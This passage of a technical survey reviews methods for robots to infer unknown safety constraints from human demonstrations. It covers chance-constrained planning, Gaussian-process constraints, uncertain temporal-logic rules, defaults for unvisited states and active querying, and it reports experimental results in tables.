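In the first main experiment, a simulated quadrotor drone with one demonstration to learn from carried a payload of unknown weight around an obstacle of uncertain size. The weight limited how much control effort the drone could safely use, so the unknown constraint had seven parameters, six for the obstacle and one for the control limit. The demonstration showed that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe, and the true limit could be anywhere between 97.85 and 100.

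The drone had to reach its goal within 30 time steps, which made it impossible to obey every consistent hypothesis. Its first plan flew above all the possible obstacles, at the risk of exceeding the control limit. Chou and colleagues compared their policy with two alternatives on constraints drawn at random from the consistent set. One, the scenario approach, samples possible constraints and obeys them all. With enough samples it can give a provable bound on the risk, but in this task it had to stop sampling when no route could obey every sample. The other, an optimistic planner, avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe states, plus a small margin, and replans after a violation.

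| Planner | Constraint violations, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Adaptive planner with the full belief | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| Scenario approach | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
| Optimistic planner | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

The adaptive planner calculated that its first plan was safe under 69 per cent of the hypotheses. Over 500,000 simulated trials, the number of violations before the drone reached its goal closely followed the predicted distribution. This is good evidence that the planner calculates its risk correctly, but it does not show that the belief was accurate, because the test constraints were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the planner used. If real obstacles tended to be larger than those in that distribution, the drone would violate constraints more often than predicted.

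The second experiment tested what happens when the model is wrong, using a seven-joint arm that had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations revealed part of the shelf. The arm planned a wide path around the uncertain area and bumped into a box on the lower shelf that was missing from the model. A single box-shaped forbidden region could not explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second, doubling the number of parameters from six to twelve. It then planned a path further out and reached the goal. The arm's joints moved through a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a planner without the demonstrations or the assumption that forbidden regions are box-shaped. An optimistic planner needed 143.31 because it kept trying neighbouring movements that were also blocked.

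The method detected the missing box because the arm hit it and no hypothesis fitted the new data. It would not have detected a missing obstacle if the omission had remained consistent with everything the arm had touched. The correction was also slow. Chou and colleagues report that updating the belief takes about 30 minutes for one contact represented by 300 possible points, but 1.4 seconds for a laser scan of 30,000 points, each known to be safe or unsafe.

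The third experiment put a drone in a maze with a laser scanner that had a two-metre range. Five demonstrations showed that there were five obstacles but revealed little about their size, which left 30 uncertain parameters. The objective was to minimize the total squared control effort. The planner allowed a possibly forbidden stretch only if the drone could scan it in advance and still brake in time. The drone might therefore use extra effort because of the uncertainty, but it should not collide with anything, provided the model was right.

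| Planner | Cost |
|---|---|
| Adaptive planner with the full belief | 1.28 ± 0.27 |
| Guaranteed-safe planner | 6.29 |
| Optimistic planner | 5.51 ± 1.65 |

The guaranteed-safe planner took a long route around everything that might be an obstacle. The optimistic planner headed for a gap that was probably a dead end and often had to turn back. The adaptive planner, which weighed the hypotheses, avoided that gap but cut through another uncertain area, where the obstacle was unlikely to block the whole passage, and had contingency plans in case it did. In this maze, the other two planners each had more than four times the adaptive planner's cost. The comparison again used constraints drawn from the planner's own belief.

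### Obstacles without a known shape

Box models take a lot of computation when a constraint has a complicated outline. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, by Chou, Wang and Berenson, replaces the boxes with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It models an unknown function g that is at most zero where a state is permitted and positive where it is forbidden. The Gaussian process gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for g(x) at every state x. The standard deviation is small near informative data and larger further away. If μ is −1 and σ is 0.5, the state is permitted with probability 0.98. If σ is 1 instead, the probability falls to 0.84.

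This model is trained on points where the KKT conditions show that the demonstrator was at the limit, so g must be 0. The conditions can also supply the direction in which g increases, which points straight into the forbidden area. The method keeps only those points where the conditions allow a single direction. If a car is also braking or turning at its own limits, several directions may explain its behaviour. A further training term pushes the model to classify all the demonstrated states as permitted by a chosen margin.

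The planner uses a rapidly-exploring random tree, a standard technique that grows a tree of possible movements from the starting point. Before adding a new state, it computes the probability that the entire path from the start to that state is permitted, and adds the state only if this is at least 1 − δ. It checks the whole path rather than each state separately because small risks accumulate. Neighbouring states tend to be permitted or forbidden together, so treating them as independent can overstate the risk. The planner therefore computes the joint probability directly, using the Gaussian process's model of how strongly the states' values are related.

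This probability is correct only if the true constraint behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process. The researchers used a Gaussian process that favours smooth functions, and it produced ripples around the corners of a box-shaped obstacle.

They also measured how often the model misclassified states, first using its mean μ(x) and then adding a safety margin of two standard deviations, so that a state counts as safe only if μ(x) + 2σ(x) is at most 0.

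| Constraint | Wrongly called safe, no margin | Wrongly called safe, with margin | Wrongly called unsafe, no margin | Wrongly called unsafe, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a cup | 0.004% | 0.000% | 0.022% | 3.5% |
| High ground, for a car | 1.7% | 0.07% | 0.4% | 65% |
| Two boxes, for a drone | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 87% |
| Tree, for a drone | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 31% |
| Obstacle, for a three-link arm | 1.4% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 71% |

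The margin removed most of the errors that could lead to violations, but it also ruled out much that was safe, except with the cup, where the demonstrations covered both sides of the wall. For the car, it marked much of the map far from the demonstrations as unsafe, which the researchers say may be desirable because it keeps plans near the data. The planner uses the joint probability instead of this margin, so the table only indicates how restrictive its plans might be.

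In the car experiment, the planner had to find routes with a safety probability of 0.9. All five routes shown obeyed the true constraint. This is encouraging but doesn't test the stated probability well, because five independent routes, each safe with probability 0.9, would all be safe 59 per cent of the time. Planning took three minutes on average, and about half of that was spent computing joint probabilities.

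### Uncertain rules about the order of actions

Some constraints apply to a sequence of actions rather than to any single action. For example, a person laying a table may have to put down the dinner plate before the small plate that goes on top of it. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After watching several people lay the table, a learner assigns a probability to each of many formulas, which can contain goals as well as prohibitions.

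Shah and colleagues define four ways to satisfy an uncertain specification:

- Most likely: satisfy the single most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, regardless of their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: maximise the sum of P(φ) s(φ) over all formulas φ, where s(φ) is 1 if the behaviour satisfies φ and −1 if it does not.
- Chance constrained: keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drop the rest, and maximise the same sum over those that remain.

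"Minimum regret" here weighs each formula by its probability, so it corresponds to the expected-penalty rule and not to minimax regret, for which Shah and colleagues cite earlier work by Regan and Boutilier. The chance-constrained criterion always gives the robot something to do, but unlike an ordinary chance constraint, it does not guarantee that the risk stays within δ. If two of the formulas it keeps contradict each other, the robot can satisfy only one of them, and its risk may be well above δ.

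In one example, three formulas have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and a robot can satisfy the first two together only by violating the third. Under maximum coverage, it satisfies the two unlikely formulas and violates the one that is probably correct. Under the probability-weighted rule, it satisfies the probable formula instead. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts whose wishes all count, and the weighted rule when the formulas are competing guesses based on demonstrations.

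To plan with a formula about order, the robot has to remember what it has already done. Shah and colleagues therefore combine the state of the environment with a record of what each formula still requires. In an abstract example, one formula has a probability of 0.3 and requires reaching W1 before W2, while another has a probability of 0.7 and requires only W2. Both forbid T0. Reaching W1 and then W2 satisfies both formulas and scores 1. Going straight to W2 scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and visiting T0 scores −1. Once the robot has reached W2 too early, it can no longer satisfy the stricter formula, and its record reflects this. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same probabilities in a dinner-table problem, where the best behaviour is to place the plate, then the bowl, and never the fork.

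The number of record states can grow quickly. For a real table with eight objects, the belief contained 25 formulas, which needed 3,025 record states. Combined with the 256 possible arrangements of the objects, this meant the robot had to learn about 774,400 states. To speed up learning, Shah and colleagues updated the robot's estimates for every record state at once after each action it tried.

They inferred a belief from 30 demonstrations, trained one policy on it for each of four settings, and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation. The true rule was that the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl had to be placed in a fixed order, which leaves 6,720 valid orders for the eight objects. This rule was only the fourth most probable formula in the belief.

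| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in simulation | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, so a robot that followed it broke that rule in about half of its attempts. Keeping two more formulas almost eliminated these violations. In 20 runs of each policy on a physical robot arm, the most likely criterion led to 8 violations and the other three led to none.

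The robot that used all 25 formulas was the safest but also used the fewest orders, at most 29 per cent of the valid ones. This restriction did little harm because all the valid orders complete the same task with the same eight placements. The delivery robot, by contrast, would have to give up the delivery to obey every hypothesis. The table-setting results therefore show the benefit of keeping several hypotheses more clearly than they show how much caution is worthwhile when it interferes with the task.

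### Balancing average and worst-case performance

A planner can also combine the average outcome with the worst cases in one objective. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced a method of this kind, BROIL, for robots that are unsure of the reward function. If a robot's return is the total reward it collects, the objective has the form

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return)

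where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot considers only its average performance, and at λ = 0 only the bad cases. The user therefore gets a range of policies and can choose one according to how much risk is acceptable.

BROIL deals with uncertain rewards instead of hard constraints, but it can handle a possible prohibition that has a finite penalty. Each constraint hypothesis then defines a different reward function. For the delivery robot with L = 10 and CVaR over the worst half of cases, the path through a1 has an expected return of 2.33 and a CVaR of −1. The robot takes that path when λ is above 0.3, because the combined score is then positive, and waits when λ is below 0.3. As with the expected-penalty rule, a high enough reward can make the robot take a route that is probably forbidden.

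The BROIL paper reports better overall performance than both a method that ignores risk and a maxmin method, which optimizes for the worst possible reward function. As with BICRL, obtaining the posterior requires repeated planning, which is a practical difficulty. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach by adjusting a policy step by step to improve the same kind of objective. It infers the posterior from people's preferences between demonstrations, which is faster. The paper reports large improvements over other imitation methods when the reward is very uncertain because there are few demonstrations.

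A simpler approach removes most of the uncertainty before the robot starts to plan. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) infer a probability distribution over the reward weight of each type of terrain. They measure how spread out each distribution is by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all values are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a chosen threshold, the robot uses the lowest possible weight for that terrain. Otherwise it uses the average. These weights produce a single cautious cost map that an ordinary planner can use. In Inverse Reward Design, by contrast, the robot plans with several reward functions while it is operating.

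In a simulated village, the method kept a ground robot entirely off dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios and exposed it to less risk than related methods in all three. Its cost map is quick to use, but it treats each type of terrain separately and so loses any connection between them. The lowest weight also depends only on how uncertain the robot is. If the demonstrations included neither water nor gravel, and the robot had no other information about them, it would avoid harmless gravel as strongly as deep water.

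## Whether to forbid states that no demonstration visited

A constraint learner needs a default for states that no demonstration visited. It can forbid those that nobody showed to be safe, which leads to over-restriction, or permit those it has no reason to forbid, which leads to violations. Most practical methods fall somewhere in between.

### The case for forbidding them

A learner that forbids every undemonstrated state doesn't have to guess what the demonstrator wanted. If the constraint is hard, meaning that the demonstrations never violate it, a robot that stays on visited states cannot violate it either.

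People can also correct over-restriction more easily than a violation. If a robot refuses a harmless route, someone will probably notice, and one more demonstration solves the problem. A violation may do damage before anyone notices it. In some settings, most untried states are also dangerous. For example, random inputs to a helicopter's controls usually cause a crash.

Some robotics researchers build this default into safety filters. A control barrier function marks out a region that a robot can always stay inside, and a filter changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep it there. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes three earlier ways to train such a function from safe demonstrations. One samples states just outside the demonstrated region and labels them unsafe. Another labels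 the outermost demonstrated states unsafe. The third simulates actions that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to take and labels the resulting states unsafe. None of these methods accounts for whether the demonstrator had anything to gain from the states it labels unsafe.

If unvisited states are forbidden, the robot can only copy what was demonstrated. Lindner and colleagues' method, for example, allows only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner replays old behaviour and may do extremely badly on a new task. When the corridor closes, the delivery robot has to wait, whether or not the other two paths are safe. Copying is also not perfectly safe in continuous space, because a robot never returns to exactly the same position and the learner must decide how close to a demonstrated state is close enough.

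### The case for permitting them

The opposite default is to look for a minimal constraint, the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations well enough. Anwar and colleagues point out that designers can often describe the main task easily but have difficulty listing what not to do. If the designers have already supplied the rules they know, the list of missing ones may be short. In that case, a learner that forbids every undemonstrated state mostly forbids harmless ones.

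Minimal constraints are also more useful in new tasks. A rule that forbids one obstacle helps any robot working in the same building, while forbidding every spot nobody walked on helps only robots that do what the demonstrators did.

The weakness is that a minimal constraint also permits forbidden places that nobody had a reason to enter.

Which default is better depends on how common prohibitions are in undemonstrated states and how bad a violation is compared with a needless refusal, and safe demonstrations don't reveal either. Suppose that one undemonstrated state in a hundred is forbidden and that the robot is equally likely to need any of them. Forbidding them all causes 99 needless refusals for every violation it prevents, so it is the better default only if a violation is more than 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. If half the states are forbidden, a violation only has to be worse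 than a needless refusal.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry's early method builds a small constraint step by step, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known reward. Under this model, ruling out trajectories with total probability m makes each remaining trajectory 1 / (1 − m) times as likely, so maximising the likelihood alone forbids every state that no demonstration visited.

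To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry consider only single prohibitions, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. They add them greedily:

1. Predict how the demonstrator would behave under the current constraint.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, compute the share of predicted trajectories that would violate it at least once.
3. Select the candidate with the largest share.
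4. Measure how much the new prohibition would improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. If the improvement is no larger than a chosen threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

Greedy selection can miss the best combination of prohibitions, but when choosing two, it rules out at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best pair would. The guaranteed share falls towards 63 per cent as the number of prohibitions grows. This bound applies to how well the constraint explains behaviour, not to how safe it is.

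The stopping rule measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P_D(τ) log(P_D(τ) / P_C(τ)) over the demonstrated trajectories τ. P_D(τ) is the share of demonstrations that follow τ, and P_C(τ) is the probability of τ under the current constraint C. If all the demonstrations follow one trajectory, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that trajectory's probability under C.

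For the delivery robot with β = 1, the model predicts that 87 per cent of unconstrained trips would cross the courtyard and 2 per cent would use the basement. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

| Cells forbidden so far | Predicted share of corridor trips | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12% | 2.14 |
| a1 or a2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| a1 or a2, and also c | 100% | 0 |

Every courtyard trip goes through both a1 and a2, so the two cells tie for first place and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily, for example by list order. Forbidding the other would then improve nothing, so the algorithm never adds it. Forbidding c, the next candidate, would reduce the divergence by 0.13. A strict stopping rule, with a threshold of 0.2, rejects c and leaves the basement permitted. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the algorithm would forbid c.

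The tie-break matters once the corridor closes. Under the strict rule, a robot that has forbidden a1 takes the basement path, and one that has forbidden a2 takes the path through a1. Under the posterior calculated earlier for three observed trips, these paths have probabilities of 0.59 and 0.67, respectively, of breaking a rule, but the algorithm's output doesn't show either risk.

More corridor trips would not change the result. Scobee and Sastry chose a divergence because it depends only on the share of demonstrations that follow each trajectory, whereas the probability of a whole data set shrinks as the set grows. But twenty trips that all avoid the basement then give the same divergence as three, although under the Boltzmann model they are much stronger evidence that the basement is forbidden.

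In a simulated 9 × 9 grid world, every constraint the algorithm selected from 100 demonstrations was correct, but it missed some of the true ones, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. Missing this constraint matters little for a robot heading to the same goal, but a robot heading to the top left might violate it.

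Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold, and found more false prohibitions at lower values and fewer when the algorithm had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the prohibitions could be wrong even when predicted behaviour closely matched the demonstrations. In the test where 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle, the algorithm marked only some of the obstacle's cells, and also marked three free cells. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing cells but added more false ones. These experiments measured how accurate the constraints were, but not how much reward a robot would earn or how often it would break a rule.

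### A sparsity penalty for neural networks

A neural network has no list of prohibitions that an algorithm could extend one at a time. Anwar and colleagues instead add a sparsity penalty to the training objective of their single-score network:

−δ × the sum of (1 − ζ(τ)) over the expert's and the imitator's trajectories

where δ is a constant below 1 and ζ(τ) is the network's feasibility score for a trajectory. Every low score makes the objective worse, so the network should give low scores only where they help to explain the expert.

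A short calculation suggests that the penalty slows the spread of prohibitions over places that the imitator visits and the expert does not, but can't reverse it by itself. Without the penalty, an imitator trajectory contributes −∇ log ζ(τ) to the training gradient, which lowers the trajectory's score. The penalty adds δ ζ(τ) ∇ log ζ(τ). If training averages both terms over trajectories in the same way, the total is −(1 − δ ζ(τ)) ∇ log ζ(τ), which still lowers the score because δ is below 1 and ζ(τ) is at most 1. The penalty also fades as ζ(τ) approaches 0, so it does little to undo a prohibition once the network has learned it.

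This may partly explain why neural methods usually forbade too much on the benchmark's grid maps. The penalty has no direct effect in places that neither the expert nor the imitator visits. A method designed to learn a minimal constraint can therefore still be too restrictive near the imitator's routes and too permissive elsewhere.

### Demonstrations of many tasks

A learner can reduce the number of states that need a default instead of choosing a better default. Kim and colleagues do this with demonstrations of many tasks in the same environment. Chou and colleagues learned shared constraints from several tasks in 2018, but their method requires special solvers and samples of trajectories that do better on the task objective than the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues use standard reinforcement learning and neural networks.

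They set up the problem as a game. For each task, one player trains a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint. A single opposing player then chooses a new constraint that maximizes these policies' cost compared with the experts'. It may choose only constraints under which the experts for every task are safe. The players take turns until the policies are about as safe as the experts.

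When there is only one task, the opposing player does well by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. This is usually impossible with many tasks, because a state that one expert avoids may be on another expert's route, and the rules of the game exclude any constraint that would make a safe expert look unsafe.

For the delivery robot, a useful extra task would be a delivery to a storeroom whose shortest route passes through c. If people take that route, c is permitted, but if they consistently take a longer one, c is probably forbidden. Another delivery, with a short route through a1 but not a2, could distinguish between the two courtyard cells in the same way, whereas more corridor trips would not help with either question.

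Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for every step inside them, and the learner did not know where they were. The ten tasks had different combinations of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. They also learned ten constraints separately and combined them by taking the average or the maximum score in each cell, but neither worked. The maximum, for example, keeps any false wall that appears in even one of the ten constraints.

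The network trained on all the tasks together recovered most of the maze, and its policies matched the experts in both reward and violations. However, it needed demonstrations for every task the researchers tested it on.

Kim and colleagues prove that, on new tasks, the learner's policies earn on average nearly as much reward as the experts' and incur little more cost. The guarantee requires that the old and new tasks be random draws from the same distribution and that the learner has seen enough old tasks. A task with a closed corridor may be outside that distribution.

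Yang and Sibai use a variant of this method to train safety filters. They assume access to a controller that pursues the task without regard for safety, and treat the places where the expert departs from it as evidence of danger. In four simulated environments, their filters outperformed two that treat the edge of the demonstrations or unlikely actions as unsafe, and performed about as well as filters trained with the correct safety labels. But if the expert departs from the controller's route for some other reason, such as habit, the learner forbids safe states.

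### Distance from the demonstrations

In positive-unlabeled learning, a program learns to separate two classes using labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, apply this to constraints. The demonstrated states are the positive examples. The unlabelled states come from a policy optimized to get more reward than the demonstrator, and probably include both permitted and forbidden states.

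Their method, PUCL, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy under the current constraint, and keep its trajectories that earn more than the demonstration from the same starting point.
2. For each state on these trajectories, compute the average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states.
3. Label the state forbidden if this distance exceeds a threshold d.
4. Train a neural network to separate the demonstrated states from all the states labelled forbidden so far.

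Adjusting the threshold d moves the method between the two defaults. When d is 0, the method labels nearly every undemonstrated state on a higher-reward trajectory as forbidden. It labels fewer of them as d grows, and none when d is large enough. Peng and Billard describe d as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, which the demonstrations do not determine, and admit that choosing it can be tricky. For a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, they assumed that about 80 per cent of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden, and set d to match.

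Labelling states by their distance from the demonstrations can miss forbidden states and mark permitted ones as forbidden. A thin obstacle right beside a demonstrated path may be closer than d, and a detour that crosses one forbidden spot may also cross a lot of permitted ground far from any demonstration. To address the first problem, PUCL also labels the state on each trajectory that is closest to those already labelled. It can address the second only with a larger d.

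In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without touching tall cylinders. Peng and Billard learned this constraint from ten demonstrations, then compared planning with it by reinforcement learning and by a steering rule that bends a straight path around forbidden regions.

| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Steering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the truly forbidden space that the learner forbids | 94.2% | 99.9% |
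| Share of the space the learner forbids that is truly forbidden | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps that break the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

More than half of the space that the learner forbade was permitted. In exchange, the arm almost never broke a rule. Peng and Billard do not report how much reward the arm lost by being this cautious. In open space it may only have taken slightly wider turns around the cylinders, but in a narrow passage the wrongly forbidden space could block the only route.

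Caution does not explain all of PUCL's advantage over earlier methods. In another experiment with the arm, the methods had to infer lower speed limits from 30 demonstrations. PUCL's constraint overlapped more with the true one than the single-score network's did (0.87 against 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match), and its policy broke the limits in 3.5 per cent of steps, against 28.1 per cent for the single-score network's. The single-score network also sometimes forbids states that the expert visited, because the imitator visits them too and training lowers the scores of whatever the imitator does. PUCL avoids this by never labelling demonstrated states as forbidden. A related method in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) also keeps data from earlier rounds, so that the network retains the prohibitions it has already learned.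 It was more accurate and broke fewer rules than one baseline in three simulated environments.

### Lower values outside the demonstrations

An agent can also treat undemonstrated states as less attractive without forbidding them. SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, does this through the agent's estimates of future reward.

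It trains a second network to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs to the demonstrations. The reward for a step from that state is then

φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s)

A step with a task reward of 1 counts as 0.89 if φ is 0.9, and as −1.97 if φ is 0.1. This gives an agent that has strayed a reason to return to familiar states.

SafeQIL also puts a soft cap on the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any estimate above the value of the action demonstrated there. Without this cap, a large reward beyond an unfamiliar state could outweigh the penalty for passing through it.

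SafeQIL's penalty depends on how unfamiliar a state is, not on whether the demonstrators gave up reward to avoid it. If cells a1 and c are equally unfamiliar, SafeQIL penalises them equally, although the demonstrators passed up a better route through a1 and had no reason to enter c. The method is therefore a softer version of forbidding every state that no demonstration visited.

The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They trained every method three times and measured average reward and safety cost per episode. Each entry in this table gives the reward first and the cost second:

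| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation only | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

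SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent in every task, by between 30 and 92 per cent, but earned much less reward. VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints, was less consistent. In the boundary task it earned almost as much reward as SafeQIL with a fifth of the cost, but in the first task it broke more rules than the unconstrained agent.

The human results show that these differences are only partly a tradeoff between reward and safety. In three of the four tasks, people earned more reward than SafeQIL and incurred no cost. In the object-pushing task, they also earned more than the unconstrained agent, so some of the shortfall in reward comes from training that did not find good behaviour.

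When the researchers removed the cap from SafeQIL on the first task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, but its standard deviation across three training runs rose from 3 to 14. They conclude that the cap makes the method more consistent. Three runs per version are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the results do not show that the cap reduces the average cost.

### Better-paying behaviour near the demonstrations

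Evidence about what demonstrators passed up can distinguish a forbidden state from an unfamiliar one. Many methods collect this evidence by letting an imitator explore, which risks breaking the rule it is trying to learn. ICSDICE, an offline method, instead uses two fixed sets of recordings, one of safe expert behaviour and one of behaviour from policies that may have broken the rules. It uses them to construct a distribution of behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's, and looks for forbidden regions there. It needs no further exploration, but somebody must already have run the potentially unsafe policies.

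Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), the method by Zhang and colleagues introduced at the start, removes the need for the second set. It predicts better-paying alternatives instead of observing them:

1. Learn a model of the robot's dynamics from the expert's recordings.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict the result.
3. Add up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the final state.
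4. Do the same for the expert's original actions. If the altered stretch has a higher total, train the constraint network to treat it as forbidden.

The estimate in step 3 excludes false improvements, such as a sprint towards a wall that might earn more reward than the expert for ten steps and then leave the robot stuck.

The method can't identify which step of a higher-reward stretch is forbidden, so it raises the network's average danger score over the whole stretch. This can mark permitted steps as forbidden too. In the courtyard, it would tend to mark both a1 and a2, whereas the greedy algorithm marks only one. Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the states on the selected stretches in their experiments really were forbidden. A second part of the training objective applies conditions based on the KKT conditions to the demonstrations, including a term that discourages scores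 that place demonstrated states very far from any limit.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers planned routes with each learned constraint. They compared them with routes planned with the true constraint, and with the imitation learner IQ-Learn. Each entry gives the return, where closer to zero is better, and the share of time in forbidden territory:

| Maze | True constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | IQ-Learn |
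|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2 / 1.8% | −55.6 / 4.2% | −45.8 / 17.4% | −89.7 / 12.4% |
| Wide | −70.2 / 3.2% | −68.5 / 8.5% | −63.4 / 20.0% | −106.5 / 0.1% |
| Disk | −48.5 / 0% | −48.3 / 8.0% | −47.1 / 14.0% | −84.0 / 4.1% |
| Zigzag | −68.3 / 6.0% | −62.4 / 9.3% | −56.4 / 20.9% | −92.3 / 8.6% |

The planner given the true constraint sometimes violated it because the robot cut corners. Its return is still a useful reference point, because ICSDICE and CF-KKT achieved higher returns but also spent more time in forbidden states. ICSDICE had the highest return of the four methods in every maze and also the most violations. CF-KKT was closer to the reference on both measures. IQ-Learn, by contrast, had returns far below what safe behaviour could achieve.

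Zhang and colleagues also compared the learned constraints directly. To put the methods on the same scale, they counted the 15 per cent of the map with the highest danger scores under each method as forbidden. CF-KKT's forbidden region had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Because every method forbids the same amount of space here, the comparison measures how well each method locates the forbidden region, but not whether it forbids too much.

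On simulated robots, CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while the other methods also had 200,000 steps from less careful policies. The entries here give the return and the number of violating steps in an episode of 1,000, averaged over ten training runs:

| Robot task | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | 1,130 / 3 | 1,257 / 88 | 65 / 6 |
| BlockedAnt | 2,449 / 15 | 2,265 / 82 | 258 / 145 |
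| BlockedHopper | 454 / 18 | 420 / 111 | 269 / 134 |

In BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, CF-KKT had a higher average return and fewer violations than ICSDICE. In Ant_ls, its return was about 10 per cent lower, but it avoided nearly all the violations. The number of violations in BlockedHopper varied widely between runs, with an average of 18 and a standard deviation of 21.

Like the minimal approach, CF-KKT collects no evidence against places that merely lower the reward, because it discards every altered stretch that has less reward than the expert's. A change that took the delivery robot from the corridor into the basement would lower its reward, so the method would discard that stretch. The network still gives the basement cell c a score, but only by extrapolation.

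## Reducing the uncertainty by asking and exploring

If the people carrying parcels always take the best permitted route, the delivery robot can watch corridor trips for a year without learning anything about the basement cell c. To learn about c, it could ask someone, watch a demonstration of a different task, or go and look.

Answering a question takes a person's time and attention. Asking breaks no rule, but the learner can break one by acting on an answer that is wrong or that it misunderstood. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite studies in which people's feedback to learning robots was often ambiguous. For example, some people gave rewards to guide what the robot would do next, and few learning programs account for rewards used this way.

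A demonstration usually takes longer than a yes-or-no answer, but people may find it more natural. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone may prefer driving for a while in a simulator to labelling many unrelated snapshots. Demonstrating carries little danger because the demonstrator knows the rules, but the learner still has to infer a prohibition from the options the demonstrator passed up, and it can infer wrongly.

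A robot can learn from its own observations without taking up human time if its sensors can recognise a forbidden state. A laser scanner can do this from a safe distance, so the planners described earlier can update their beliefs on the way, whereas a bump sensor needs a collision. Sensors cannot detect many rules, such as a ban on entering somebody's office. For these, the robot can only act and let a person judge the recording, which takes human time and risks a violation. *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) separates the problem of choosing what to ask people from that of exploring to collect behaviour for them to judge.

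### What a question is worth

Suppose the penalty for a violation is so high that the robot enters only cells it knows to be permitted. With six equally likely hypotheses left, it waits and earns 0. Before deciding, it may ask whether certain cells are forbidden. We can measure how useful the answer would be in two ways.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the robot is. The entropy of n equally likely hypotheses is log₂ n bits, so the robot starts with 2.58 bits for its six hypotheses. The value of information is the expected reward of the best plan after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of the best plan without it.

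| Cells the robot asks about | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| a2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| a1 | 0.92 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3.5 |
| a1 and a2 | 1.58 | 3 |
| a1 and c | 1.92 | 5.33 |

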